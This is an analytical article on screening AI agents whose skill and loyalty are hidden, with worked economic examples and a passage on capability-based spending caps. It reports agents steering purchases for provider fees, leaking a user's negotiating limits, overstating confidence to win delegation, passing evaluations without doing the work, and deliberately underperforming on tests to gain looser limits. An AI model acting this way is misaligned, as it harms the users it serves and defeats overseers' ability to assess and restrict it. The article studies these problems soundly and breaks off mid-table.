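# Screening AI agents when skill and loyalty are both hidden and correlated

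## Buying the services of an AI agent whose skill and loyalty are hidden

An AI agent is a software system, usually based on a large language model, that carries out multistep tasks for a person or firm with little supervision. It can search for products, compare offers, negotiate and pay. The buyer often cannot observe how skilled the agent is or whose interests it serves. Economists have studied contracts under hidden information since the 1970s. One of their main tools is screening, in which the uninformed side offers several contracts and learns something from the one the other side picks. Most of that theory deals with a single hidden trait, but an AI agent has at least two that matter to its buyer, skill and loyalty, and they may be related.

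A manufacturer needs a year's supply of packaging and hires an AI agent to negotiate the contract. The supplier would settle for $92,000, but the manufacturer doesn't know this. One agent might overlook a volume discount and agree to $100,000. Another might find the discount but still agree to $100,000 because its provider (the company that offers the agent) earns a fee from this supplier on every contract signed at full price. The bill is the same in both cases, so the manufacturer cannot tell whether the agent lacked skill or loyalty.

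*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives a simple retail example of the second failure. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. Companies currently have no obligation to disclose such conflicts of interest, according to *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford policy brief. The brief's main example is Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from competing websites on a customer's behalf. Amazon does not tell customers how the agent weighs their interests against the company's margins and advertising relationships. The brief shows that Amazon has a motive to steer purchases, but it documents no case of steering.

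An agent can also fail its buyer when no one has paid for the failure. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) give the example of a used-car sale in which the seller asks $15,000 and tells her agent not to reveal that she would accept $12,000. When the other party asks for the lowest price, the agent names $12,000. The other party then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $11,500, and the agent accepts, adding that the seller seems motivated. Li and Shi attribute such lapses to training that teaches models to defer to whoever is speaking to them. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a similar lapse in a current model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints during a rental negotiation. A completed deal is also weak evidence that an agent served its user well. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of delegated bargaining,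 open-weight models breached a duty to the user in 48% of the agreements they reached.

### Skill, loyalty and the four types

Skill, or competence, is how well the agent could serve the buyer if it tried. Loyalty is how far the agent uses its skill for the buyer rather than for its provider, a counterparty or some other aim. This definition does not depend on motive, so it covers both an agent swayed by a commission and one that gives in to the counterparty. Huang and colleagues define loyalty more narrowly, as keeping exploitable information from the counterparty and resisting its manipulation, which leaves out a provider's own side deals.

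Lawyers have long treated skill and loyalty separately. NYU Law's *AI and agency law* notes that agency law imposes duties of both loyalty and care on anyone who acts for someone else. The law firm ZwillGen describes the duty of care as doing the work well and the duty of loyalty as putting the client first. The AI AGENT Act, a bill now before the US Senate, would require AI agents to act with a duty of loyalty to their user, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Warner formally introduced the bill on July 21, 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports.

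A type is one combination of skill and loyalty, so two levels of each give four types. The packaging contract shows how the types differ, using illustrative prices.

| Type | Best price the agent could get | Price the buyer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled-loyal | $92,000 | $92,000 |
| Skilled-disloyal | $92,000 | $100,000 |
| Unskilled-loyal | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Unskilled-disloyal | $100,000 | $104,000 |

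The skilled but disloyal agent and the unskilled but loyal agent produce the same price, but they require different remedies. A better model would help the buyer only with the unskilled agent. How much a buyer can infer about one trait from the other depends on the correlation between them, a number from −1 to 1 that is positive when skilled agents are more often loyal than unskilled ones.

### Adverse selection, signalling and screening

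A buyer faces two problems of hidden information, for which *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the standard definitions. Adverse selection concerns what an agent already is before the contract, and moral hazard concerns what it does afterwards out of the buyer's sight. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) studies a clear case of moral hazard, in which a provider secretly routes a client's tasks to a cheaper model and the client cannot tell a deliberate drop in quality from bad luck. Skill and loyalty exist before the contract, so choosing between agents is a problem of adverse selection. The two problems overlap in practice because a disloyal agent does its damage through hidden actions after the contract.

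Adverse selection occurs when hidden quality drives good sellers out of a market. The economist George Akerlof showed this effect with used cars, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) explains it. Suppose that half the cars are good. A good car is worth 10 to a buyer and 8 to its owner, and a bad one is worth 4 and 3. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, 7. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) predicts a similar problem for AI agents, especially new ones with little public record. Benchmark scores are a limited guide to real work, so buyers may adopt agents more slowly and pay less for them, which gives good agents fewer chances to prove themselves.

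Markets have two standard ways to deal with hidden information, signalling and screening. *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1990) distinguishes them by who moves first. In signalling, the informed side moves first, as when a provider pays for an independent certificate before it looks for customers. In screening, the uninformed side moves first, as when a buyer posts several contracts and waits to see which one a provider accepts.

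Signalling works only if the signal is harder for some types to send than for others. *Signalling*, a textbook chapter by Rasmusen (2005), illustrates this with education. Able workers produce 5.5 and less able workers produce 2. A degree adds nothing to output, but earning one takes effort worth about 1.45 to an able worker and 4 to a less able worker. If employers pay 5.5 to graduates and 2 to everyone else, an able worker is left with about 4.05 after studying, which is more than the 2 available without a degree, while a less able worker is left with only 1.5 and so doesn't study. If the degree took the same effort from both, less able workers would study whenever able workers did, and employers couldn't use the degree to distinguish them.

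In screening, one side offers a menu of contracts and the other side chooses from it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the classic case, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's work on insurance. Insurers cannot see who is a bad risk, so they offer full cover at a high premium and partial cover, with a deductible, at a low premium. People who expect to claim choose full cover, and the rest choose partial cover. Economists call this outcome separation, because different types choose different contracts. When all types end up with the same contract, they call it pooling or bunching.

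Some writers on AI use "screening" more loosely. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) applies the word to benchmark tests that a firm runs before it adopts a model. These tests measure performance directly, whereas a buyer who offers a menu learns only from the choice, which has to be in the chooser's own interest.

### A menu for one hidden trait

Suppose for now that every agent is loyal and only skill is hidden. Each unit of work costs a skilled provider 2 and an unskilled provider 4, perhaps because the skilled provider's agent needs fewer attempts and less human correction. The buyer offers a small job of one unit that pays 4 and a large job of three units that pays 8. Each provider's profit is the payment minus the cost of the work.

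| Provider | Small job | Large job |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 4 − 2 = 2 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Unskilled | 4 − 4 = 0 | 8 − 12 = −4 |

The buyer can tell the two types of provider apart without testing them, because they choose different jobs. The unskilled provider takes the small job, since it would lose 4 on the large one. The skilled provider earns 2 on either job and takes the large one, because by convention an indifferent provider takes the contract meant for it. Paying one cent more for the large job would make the skilled provider prefer it.

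The menu works because it satisfies two kinds of constraint. The participation constraints require that each type earn at least what it could get by walking away, which here is zero. The unskilled provider earns exactly that. The incentive constraints require that no type prefer a contract meant for another type. The skilled provider would earn exactly as much from the small job as from the large one, so it has no reason to switch.

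Three units of work cost the skilled provider 6, so a buyer who could see its skill would pay 6 for the large job. When skill is hidden, the skilled provider would turn down that offer and take the small job, where it would earn a profit of 2 instead of nothing. The buyer therefore has to pay 8 for the large job. Economists call the extra 2 an information rent, the profit a type must receive so that it does not imitate another. The rent equals the difference in cost per unit between the types (2) multiplied by the size of the small job (one unit), so halving the small job and its pay would halve the rent.

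That gives the buyer a reason to make the unskilled provider's contract less attractive, or to drop it. Suppose each unit of work is worth 5 to the buyer. If the buyer offers both jobs, it gains 7 from a skilled provider (15 − 8) and 1 from an unskilled one (5 − 4). If it withdraws the small job, it can cut the price of the large job to 6, so it gains 9 from a skilled provider and nothing from an unskilled one. The buyer gains more on average by withdrawing the small job when more than a third of providers are skilled.

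These results depend on a condition called single crossing, which means that one type always needs less extra pay than the other to accept more of some contract term. Here the term is the amount of work. Moving from the small job to the large one adds two units, which cost the skilled provider 4 and the unskilled provider 8, so any extra payment between 4 and 8 attracts only the skilled provider. The condition also rules out any menu that gives the large job to the unskilled provider and the small one to the skilled provider, because the extra pay would have to be at least 8 for the unskilled provider to accept the large job and at most 4 for the skilled provider to turn it down.

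Single crossing also keeps larger problems manageable. Rochet and Stole explain in *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening* that with ten skill levels, one type might imitate another in 90 ways. Under single crossing and some mild conditions, a buyer designing the menu needs to consider only nine of them, each between neighbouring levels. Types with two traits have no such natural order. A buyer could number the four types of AI agent from one to four, but single crossing may not hold in that order. Rochet and Stole suggest that the field has concentrated on one trait because that case is easier to analyse.

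### Why the same menu does not sort by loyalty

Two skilled providers each have a cost of 2 per unit. One is loyal, and the other receives a flat commission of 3 from a supplier whichever job it takes. The loyal provider earns 2 on either job, and the disloyal one earns 5. Because the commission is the same for both jobs, it does not change how the jobs compare, and the two providers choose alike. More generally, a menu can separate types only if some term in it costs one type more than the other. The amount of work does this for skill but not for loyalty, because disloyalty does not in itself make work more expensive.

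Disloyalty may even lower a provider's cost of doing the work. Suppose the supplier pays an unskilled provider a commission of 2 on each unit of work. This lowers the provider's net cost per unit from 4 to 2, the same as a skilled, loyal provider's. It earns 2 on either job and will accept the large one. The menu sorted providers perfectly by skill when all of them were loyal, but now an agent that is neither skilled nor loyal gets the three-unit job.

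A buyer could exploit the commission in the other direction, by adding a job to the menu that attracts the provider who receives it. A skilled provider with a commission of 1 per unit has a net cost of 1 per unit. If the buyer adds a job of five units that pays 11, this provider earns 6 and accepts, while the skilled-loyal provider would earn only 1 and declines. Accepting the job reveals the side income, but by then the buyer has promised its largest job to the agent it should trust least.

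Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) prove a result with the same logic in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. Their model measures disloyalty as bias, the distance between what the agent wants and what the buyer wants. For example, an agent might choose how much to spend, up to a cap set by the buyer. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it. An agent with bias b wants to spend b more than the right amount. If the buyer knew the bias, its best cap would be 1 − b, which is 0.9 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.7 for a bias of 0.3. But the agent with the larger bias would claim the smaller one to get the looser cap. Incentive constraints allow the buyer to give looser caps only to more biased agents, the opposite of what it wants. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that a single cap for everyone does at least as well as any menu, provided the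 cap is no lower than the largest possible bias. If the two biases are equally likely, the best common cap is about 0.78.

The result assumes that all agents are equally capable, and it covers only menus of permissions without payments. It therefore does not rule out terms that burden a disloyal provider more than a loyal one, such as a guarantee that pays the buyer when the agent fails or a right to inspect the provider's records.

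### Who chooses from the menu

In an ordinary purchase, the chooser is the provider, a company that signs contracts and cares about profit. It knows some of what the buyer wants to learn, such as which suppliers pay it commissions and whether it earns more when customers buy from its partners. It may know much less about how its own agent behaves. Bergemann and colleagues describe the behaviour and capabilities of AI systems as by-products of training that developers discover rather than specify in advance. Responsibility is also divided because, as *AI Agents are not ready* points out, trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an agent does. For example, the company selling a negotiation agent may have built it on a model that another company trained.

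A provider's choice from a menu can reveal only what the provider knows about its own agent. If providers in the two-job example cannot tell whether their cost is 2 or 4 and think both equally likely, each expects a cost of 3 per unit. Each then expects to earn 1 on the small job and lose 1 on the large one, so all of them take the small job, and the menu that separated the types before now pools them. A provider that has tested its agent has partial knowledge, and its choice can reveal no more than that. On loyalty, a well-designed menu might therefore expose a commission, which the provider knows about, but a tendency to give in to pushy counterparties could stay hidden from both buyer and provider.

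Some models treat the AI system itself as the chooser. Rauba and colleagues apply the theory to language models that receive subtasks from a supervising model, and Bergemann and colleagues let the AI system report its own type and then act within the permissions or rewards that follow. The designer offers access or reward instead of money. This approach requires the system to have stable preferences, or at least to choose coherently enough to look as if it did. Bergemann and colleagues defend this assumption with evidence that existing AI models choose coherently and with the expectation that commercial pressure will make later ones more coherent. The system must also know its type before it reports, or act as if it knew. It can meet this condition without insight into itself, as long as a system with a strong bias reliably chooses differently from one with a weak bias. If a system's choices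 change with the wording of the request, a menu cannot reliably reveal its type.

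## What a test of skill reveals about loyalty

Before offering the provider a contract, a buyer can test an agent's skill by having it renegotiate old deals in which the supplier's lowest price later became known, and comparing its results with that price. Loyalty is harder to measure, because an agent that serves the buyer well in a test may serve someone else once a real supplier offers its provider a commission. The buyer may therefore have to guess an agent's loyalty from its skill. If skilled agents are disloyal often enough, the buyer does better with an agent that failed the test.

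Suppose the skill test is accurate, which also means that no skilled agent fails it on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues' model allows for deliberate failure.

### The correlation in a two-by-two table

Suppose also that half of all agents are skilled and half are loyal. The correlation φ (phi) between the two traits then determines how common each type is.

| | Loyal | Disloyal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
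| Skilled | (1 + φ)/4 | (1 − φ)/4 | 1/2 |
| Unskilled | (1 − φ)/4 | (1 + φ)/4 | 1/2 |

When φ is 0, the traits are independent and each type makes up a quarter of the market. When φ is 1, all skilled agents are loyal and all unskilled agents are disloyal. When φ is −1, the reverse holds.

Before the test, any agent has a 50% chance of being loyal. The probability that a skilled agent is loyal is the share of agents that are both skilled and loyal divided by the share that are skilled. This equals (1 + φ)/2, where φ is the correlation between skill and loyalty. For an unskilled agent, the probability is (1 − φ)/2. Passing the skill test therefore raises an agent's chance of being loyal to 80% if φ = 0.6 and lowers it to 20% if φ = −0.6.

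For markets with other proportions, the general formula is

φ = (SL × UD − SD × UL) / √(S × U × L × D),

where SL is the share of skilled-loyal agents, UD the share of unskilled-disloyal agents and so on, and S, U, L and D are the total shares of skilled, unskilled, loyal and disloyal agents.

To estimate φ, a buyer has to measure both traits in the same sample of agents from the market. A researcher who instead picks 50 skilled and 50 unskilled agents and then tests their loyalty has set the proportion of skilled agents in advance. *Biostatistics*, a guide to reading two-by-two tables, warns against calculating a correlation from such data. But the loyalty rate in each group is still valid, and a buyer choosing between a skilled and an unskilled agent needs only those two rates.

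### What each type is worth to the buyer

The buyer's choice also depends on how much good or harm each type does. The values below are illustrative and net of the agent's price.

| Type | What the agent does | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled-loyal | Finds the best deal and secures it for the buyer | 10 |
| Unskilled-loyal | Works for the buyer but misses opportunities | 6 |
| Unskilled-disloyal | Works for someone else, with limited success | 4 |
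| Skilled-disloyal | Works for someone else, effectively | 2 |

Skill adds 4 to the value of a loyal agent and subtracts 2 from the value of a disloyal one, because it makes an agent better at whatever it pursues. An unskilled agent that tries to steer purchases towards a favoured supplier may do it so clumsily that the buyer notices. A skilled one can steer more purchases and give a plausible reason each time.

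Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove an extreme version of this claim for an agent that maximises an objective which only approximates what its designer wants. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent brings about a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get even one code change accepted, let alone cause serious damage. They also find that an agent with the right limit on its capability produces valuable outcomes despite its faulty objective. More skill can therefore help the buyer up to some point, and an ordinary shopping agent may be well below that point.

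People's judgments of one another show a similar pattern. In *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart*, Landy, Piazza and Goodwin asked 113 students which traits they would prefer in a person they knew to be immoral. On average, the students preferred that person to be incompetent. In a later experiment with 225 participants, competence improved the impression of a slightly immoral man and slightly worsened the impression of a very immoral one, though the latter result narrowly missed statistical significance. These opinions about character are weak evidence of how much harm a disloyal agent would do, but they suggest that many buyers would rank the four types this way only when the disloyalty is serious.

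The ranking of the two disloyal types no longer holds when disloyalty is mild. In the packaging example, the skilled-disloyal agent paid $100,000 and the unskilled-disloyal one paid $104,000, so on price alone the buyer was better off with the skilled one. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models a partly disloyal agent that values both its owner's profit and a score of its own, such as one for passing an evaluation without doing the intended work. The agent divides its computing capacity between the two. If both uses have diminishing returns and prices stay the same, an agent with more capacity puts some of the extra into useful work, and its owner gains. Other firms may lose, because in Pinter's model diverted capacity raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm.

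The ranking can also fail when incompetence is dangerous. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes harms caused by misdirected competence from those caused by incompetence. An agent with access to the buyer's bank account could do great damage by mistake, and in that job the unskilled-disloyal agent might be the worst of the four.

### When the buyer should prefer an unskilled agent

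With the values in the table, the expected value of a skilled agent is

10 × (1 + φ)/2 + 2 × (1 − φ)/2 = 6 + 4φ,

and that of an unskilled agent is

6 × (1 − φ)/2 + 4 × (1 + φ)/2 = 5 − φ.

| φ | Chance that a skilled agent is loyal | Value of a skilled agent | Value of an unskilled agent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 20% | 3.6 | 5.6 | Unskilled |
| 0 | 50% | 6.0 | 5.0 | Skilled |
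| 0.6 | 80% | 8.4 | 4.4 | Skilled |

The two values are equal when 6 + 4φ = 5 − φ, which gives φ = −0.2. Below that point the buyer should prefer the unskilled agent. The threshold is below zero because the buyer is better off with a skilled agent when the traits are independent. In that case, skill gains the buyer 4 half the time, when the agent is loyal, and loses the buyer 2 half the time, when the agent is disloyal, for an average gain of 1.

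The threshold depends heavily on how much harm a skilled-disloyal agent does. If that agent is worth v instead of 2 and the other values stay the same, the threshold is −v/(12 − v). For v = 4, where skill makes no difference to a disloyal agent's value, it is −0.5. For v = −4, it is 0.25, and the buyer should hire a skilled agent only if the chance that it is loyal exceeds 62.5%. For v = 6, a skilled-disloyal agent is worth as much as an unskilled-loyal one, and the buyer never does better with an unskilled agent. The packaging contract fits this case if only price matters, because both of those agents paid $100,000. A buyer therefore needs to estimate the damage as well as the correlation, though for a low-stakes job it can usually just hire the most skilled agent.

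Buyers may assume that skill and loyalty are positively correlated. Landy and colleagues had more than 900 people rate others they knew, and ratings of morality and competence correlated at about 0.5 on average. In six studies with 1,567 participants, *Unethical and Inept?* found that people judged someone who had behaved badly to be less competent, even though people tend to believe the two traits are unrelated. If buyers think about AI agents this way, they will read a high skill score as a sign of loyalty. A buyer who assumes that φ is 0.5 when it is −0.6 hires the skilled agent and gets 3.6 on average, but would have got 5.6 from the unskilled one.

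Even a perfect skill test can be worthless to the buyer. Without a test, the buyer hires at random and gets the average of the two skill groups' expected values, 5.5 + 1.5φ. With one, it can hire from the better group, which raises the expected value by |0.5 + 2.5φ|. That gain is zero at φ = −0.2, where both groups are worth 5.2 because the more skilled group's lower loyalty cancels out its advantage in skill.

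### What a loyalty test is worth

Now suppose the buyer has found a skilled agent and can pay for a perfect test of its loyalty. If the agent fails, the buyer replaces it with an unskilled agent whose loyalty nobody has tested. The buyer might have to do this if all the skilled agents on offer use the same underlying model, since a second one could well have the same fault.

If φ is at least −0.2, the buyer would have hired the skilled agent anyway. The test changes the outcome only when the agent is disloyal, which has a probability of (1 − φ)/2. The buyer then gets a replacement worth 5 − φ instead of an agent worth 2, a gain of 3 − φ. The test is therefore worth

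(1 − φ)(3 − φ)/2.

If φ is below −0.2, the buyer would otherwise have hired an unskilled agent. Now the test changes the outcome only when the skilled agent turns out to be loyal, which has a probability of (1 + φ)/2. The buyer gets 10 instead of 5 − φ, a gain of 5 + φ, and the test is worth

(1 + φ)(5 + φ)/2.

| φ | Worth of a skill test | Worth of a loyalty test on a skilled agent |
|---|---|---|
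| −0.6 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 1.92 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 2.00 | 0.48 |

The loyalty test is worth most, 1.92, at φ = −0.2, where the skill test is worth nothing. Without the loyalty test, the buyer would have no reason to favour either agent at that point and might choose at random. The value of the loyalty test falls to zero as φ approaches 1 or −1, because the agent's skill already reveals its loyalty.

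Even when skill and loyalty have a strong positive correlation, a skill test can leave much disloyalty undetected. At φ = 0.6, one skilled agent in five is disloyal and worth 8 less to the buyer than a loyal one. Testing a skilled agent's loyalty is still worth only 0.48, because four times in five the result confirms the buyer's choice, and otherwise the buyer switches to an unskilled agent worth only 4.4. A rational buyer would therefore not pay 0.5 for the test.

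At that price, testing is worthwhile only when φ is between about −0.76 and 0.59. In a market where φ is 0.58, a buyer tests its skilled agent and never hires one that is skilled but disloyal. In a slightly more trustworthy market, where φ is 0.6, the buyer skips the test, and a fifth of the agents it hires are skilled but disloyal, the type that harms it most. It still does slightly better than the first buyer, averaging 8.40 against 8.33 after the first buyer pays for the test. But buyers who don't test collect no evidence about loyalty, so they might not notice if the correlation weakened.

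The test is worth little at φ = 0.6 partly because the replacement is poor. If the buyer could replace a rejected agent with another untested skilled agent whose loyalty was unrelated to the first's, the test would be worth 2(1 − φ²), or 1.28. A buyer who can choose among several independent skilled agents therefore has more reason to test than one who depends on a single model.

Where most skilled agents are loyal, a loyalty test has to be very accurate to be worth anything. Suppose the test catches every disloyal agent but also fails one loyal agent in ten. At φ = 0.6, 8% of the skilled agents that the buyer tests are loyal agents that fail, and the buyer loses 5.6 by replacing each of them. The average loss is about 0.45 per skilled agent tested, which leaves the test worth only 0.03. At φ = −0.2, the same test would still be worth 1.73, because fewer skilled agents are loyal and the replacement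 is better.

### Correlation created by selection

The correlation a buyer faces depends on which agents are still in the market as well as on how developers build them. Suppose skill and loyalty start out independent, with a quarter of agents in each type. Buyers see the price an agent obtains but not whom it serves, and they drop any agent that pays more than $100,000 for the packaging. This removes the unskilled-disloyal agents, which paid $104,000. The skilled-disloyal agents stay, even if they do more damage overall, because some of that damage never appears in the price, such as when an agent tells the supplier how much the buyer is prepared to pay next year.

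Each of the three remaining types now makes up a third of the market. Two-thirds of the agents are skilled and two-thirds are loyal, so

φ = (1/3 × 0 − 1/3 × 1/3) / √(2/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/3) = −0.5.

No agent has changed, but the correlation between skill and loyalty has fallen from 0 to −0.5. All the unskilled agents still in the market are loyal, because an agent with neither trait would have lost its customers, while only half of the skilled agents are loyal. A skilled agent is worth (10 + 2)/2 = 6 on average and an unskilled one is also worth 6, so the buyer no longer has a reason to prefer skill.

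The threshold of −0.2 does not apply to this market, because it assumes that half of all agents are skilled and half are loyal. Applying it here would lead the buyer to reject skilled agents that are just as good as unskilled ones. For any mix of types with the original four values, the buyer should prefer a skilled agent when p exceeds (1 + q)/4, where p is the chance that a skilled agent is loyal and q is the chance that an unskilled one is. After the selection, q is 1 and p is 0.5, so the buyer is indifferent. If only half of the unskilled-disloyal agents had left, φ would be about −0.17 and an unskilled agent would be worth 5.33, so the buyer would still prefer a skilled one.

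Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox or collider bias. The physician and statistician Joseph Berkson drew attention to it in 1946. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, give the example of a prestigious school that selects for academic and sporting ability. The two abilities are almost unrelated in the general population but strongly correlated among the pupils. *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024) gives a similar example about a college and explains that the correlation is negative because applicants with neither talent are missing. The effect has also misled medical researchers. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes a professor's claim, based on autopsies, that people with hardened arteries were less likely to have cancer. Differences in how often the two diseases kill could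 have produced that pattern even if they were unrelated among the living.

Griffith and colleagues explain that whether selection makes the correlation negative or positive depends on how the two traits combine to affect an agent's chance of staying in the market. If lacking either trait halves that chance and lacking both cuts it to a quarter, independent traits stay independent. If lacking both cuts it further, as in the packaging example, the correlation becomes negative. If buyers instead caught and removed all the skilled but disloyal agents and no others, the correlation would be 0.5, and every skilled agent left in the market would be loyal and worth 10.

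According to Griffith and colleagues, a correlation that comes from selection is still useful for predicting new cases if they went through the same selection as the old ones. A buyer choosing among established agents can therefore rely on it. But the correlation comes from which agents buyers kept, so a provider would not make its agent more loyal by making it less skilled. The pattern also doesn't extend to new agents, which buyers have not yet had the chance to drop. If skill and loyalty are independent among new agents, a buyer who judged an unskilled new agent by the established ones would expect a value of 6 and get 5 on average.

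## Setting an agent's authority by its tested capability

The skill test in the previous section was accurate only because no skilled agent failed it on purpose. A buyer who prefers unskilled agents gives skilled ones a reason to fail. If φ is −0.6 and every skilled agent fails deliberately, a buyer who hires from the agents that fail gets an average agent, worth 4.6, instead of the expected 5.6.

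Bergemann and colleagues study what a buyer can still learn from a test that agents may fail on purpose. In their model, the buyer sets the highest action each agent may take, such as a spending limit, rather than accepting or rejecting the agent. The buyer can make that limit depend on the agent's score. They have in mind AI developers, who test a system and then decide how much freedom to give it. A firm that raises an agent's purchasing limit after a trial period faces the same problem.

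### Hiding capability and faking it

Passing a hard test proves that an agent has at least the capability the test requires. Failing it proves very little, because an agent that can negotiate a complicated contract, for example, can also bungle one on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues build this asymmetry into their model by assuming that an agent can imitate any less capable agent but never a more capable one.

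The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont introduced this kind of partly verifiable information in 1986. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) studies settings where people can hide evidence but not fabricate it, and suggests this may explain why organisations so often use cutoff rules, which approve anyone who shows enough evidence.

The asymmetry applies to what an agent does but not to what it says about itself, because an agent can overstate its confidence as easily as understate it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) had a language model play an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. They told the model its true chance of success on each task and let it report its confidence to the user. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. A buyer should therefore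 base a spending limit on work the agent has completed.

### The buyer's ideal cap

As in the first section's spending example, the right amount to spend, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for $100,000. An agent with bias b prefers to spend θ + b. The buyer's loss is the square of the gap between what the agent spends and θ.

Agents now also differ in capability. An agent with capability c cannot spend more than c, perhaps because larger orders involve more suppliers than it can coordinate. If the buyer sets a cap of a, the agent spends the smallest of θ + b, c and a.

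For a known bias b, the best cap is 1 − b. A cap a binds only when the agent would otherwise exceed it, which happens when the right amount, θ, is above a − b. In those cases θ is equally likely to be anywhere from a − b to 1, and the buyer does best when the cap equals the midpoint of that range. Solving a = (a − b + 1)/2 gives a = 1 − b. For a bias of 0.3, for example, a cap of 0.7 binds when the right amount is between 0.4 and 1, and the midpoint of that range is 0.7.

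If the agent cannot spend as much as 1 − b, the buyer has no reason to restrain it. The ideal cap for an agent with capability c and bias b is therefore

min{c, 1 − b}.

For any cap a between b and c, the buyer's expected loss is

ab² + (1 − a)³/3 − 2b³/3.

As the cap rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − a)². The first term is the increase in loss from letting a biased agent overspend more, and the second is the reduction from letting it spend more when the buyer needs more.

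Bergemann and colleagues make the strong simplifying assumption that an agent's bias is an exact function of its capability, b(c), and that the buyer knows this function but not c. If agents always did their best, a capability test would therefore also reveal their bias.

### Why caps must rise with tested capability

Suppose the buyer announces a cap for every possible score. Every agent prefers a higher cap, because it adds options and removes none. An agent with capability c can get the cap for any score up to c. If a lower score brings a higher cap, the agent will aim for the lower score.

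Each agent therefore gets the loosest cap offered for any score it can reach. A stronger agent can reach every score a weaker one can, so its cap is never tighter. If caps loosen as scores rise, the schedule works as announced, because each agent gets its loosest cap by doing its best. A schedule that tightens the cap at any point as scores rise leads some agents to underperform to get a looser one.

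The buyer also has to avoid giving weak agents higher limits than they can use. A limit of 0.9 for a score of 0.6 would make no difference to an agent that can spend only 0.6, but stronger agents would score 0.6 on purpose to get it. The buyer can lower that limit to 0.6 without affecting the weak agent.

When agents differ only in bias, as in the first section, any agent can claim any bias, and a menu of caps does no better than a single cap. Testing capability can improve on a single cap because weaker agents cannot pass as stronger ones. Whether it does depends on how bias changes with capability.

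### When more capable agents are less biased

Bergemann and colleagues work through three patterns of bias. In one of them, b = 0.5 − 0.4c, so bias falls as capability rises.

| Capability (c) | Bias (b) | 1 − b | Ideal cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The ideal cap rises with capability, so the buyer can announce the ideal cap for each capability level. An agent with capability 1 gets a cap of 0.9 and would get a tighter one if it underperformed on the test. An agent with capability 0.9 would also like the 0.9 cap, but it can't pass the harder test. The buyer therefore does as well as if it knew every agent's capability and bias (the first part of the paper's Proposition 3).

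The buyer does as well as with full knowledge whenever min{c, 1 − b(c)} never falls as capability c rises. Falling bias guarantees this, but bias can also rise with capability over some range, provided that the agents in that range are too weak to reach the level at which the buyer would want to stop them.

### When more capable agents are more biased

Now suppose b = 0.4c − 0.1. The ideal cap equals the agent's own capability until c reaches about 0.79, then falls. An agent with capability 0.8 has a bias of 0.22 and an ideal cap of 0.78, while an agent with capability 1 has a bias of 0.3 and an ideal cap of 0.7. If the buyer announces these two caps, the stronger agent scores 0.8 on the test to get a limit of 0.78 instead of 0.7. It then uses its full ability up to that limit.

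The buyer can do slightly better by giving both agents the same cap. If the two agents are equally common, the best common cap is the one at which loosening it slightly would help with one agent exactly as much as it would hurt with the other. This happens when (1 − a)² equals the average of the two squared biases:

a = 1 − √((0.22² + 0.3²)/2) ≈ 0.737.

No rising schedule can improve on a cap of 0.737 for both agents. From there, slightly raising the weaker agent's cap benefits the buyer at a rate of about 0.021, and slightly raising the stronger agent's cap hurts the buyer at the same rate. To gain, the buyer would have to raise the weaker agent's cap by more than the stronger agent's, and then the stronger agent would underperform. Larger changes don't help either, because the looser a cap is, the less benefit and the more harm come from loosening it further.

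The second part of Proposition 3 extends this argument to a continuous range of capabilities. When bias rises with capability, testing gives the buyer nothing beyond what it could get from one common cap. If that cap binds, it satisfies

a* = 1 − √E[b² given c above a*].

The average covers only agents with capability above a*, because the cap doesn't affect the others. The proof again compares the common cap with any other rising schedule. Among these agents, the buyer benefits from looser caps for the weaker ones and tighter caps for the stronger ones, and the two effects cancel at a*. A rising schedule changes the caps in the wrong direction, so on average it can only increase the buyer's loss.

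If capability is equally likely to be anywhere in a range up to 1, the common cap for this pattern of bias is about 0.75. Agents above that level have biases between 0.2 and 0.3, with a root-mean-square bias of about 0.25. If no agent had a capability above 0.75, the buyer would not need a cap, even though bias would still rise with capability.

The formula shows that the test is useless in this case, but not how much the buyer loses as a result. The buyer's expected losses for the two agents above are as follows.

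| Rule | Agent with c = 0.8 | Agent with c = 1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.0343 | 0.0720 | 0.0531 |
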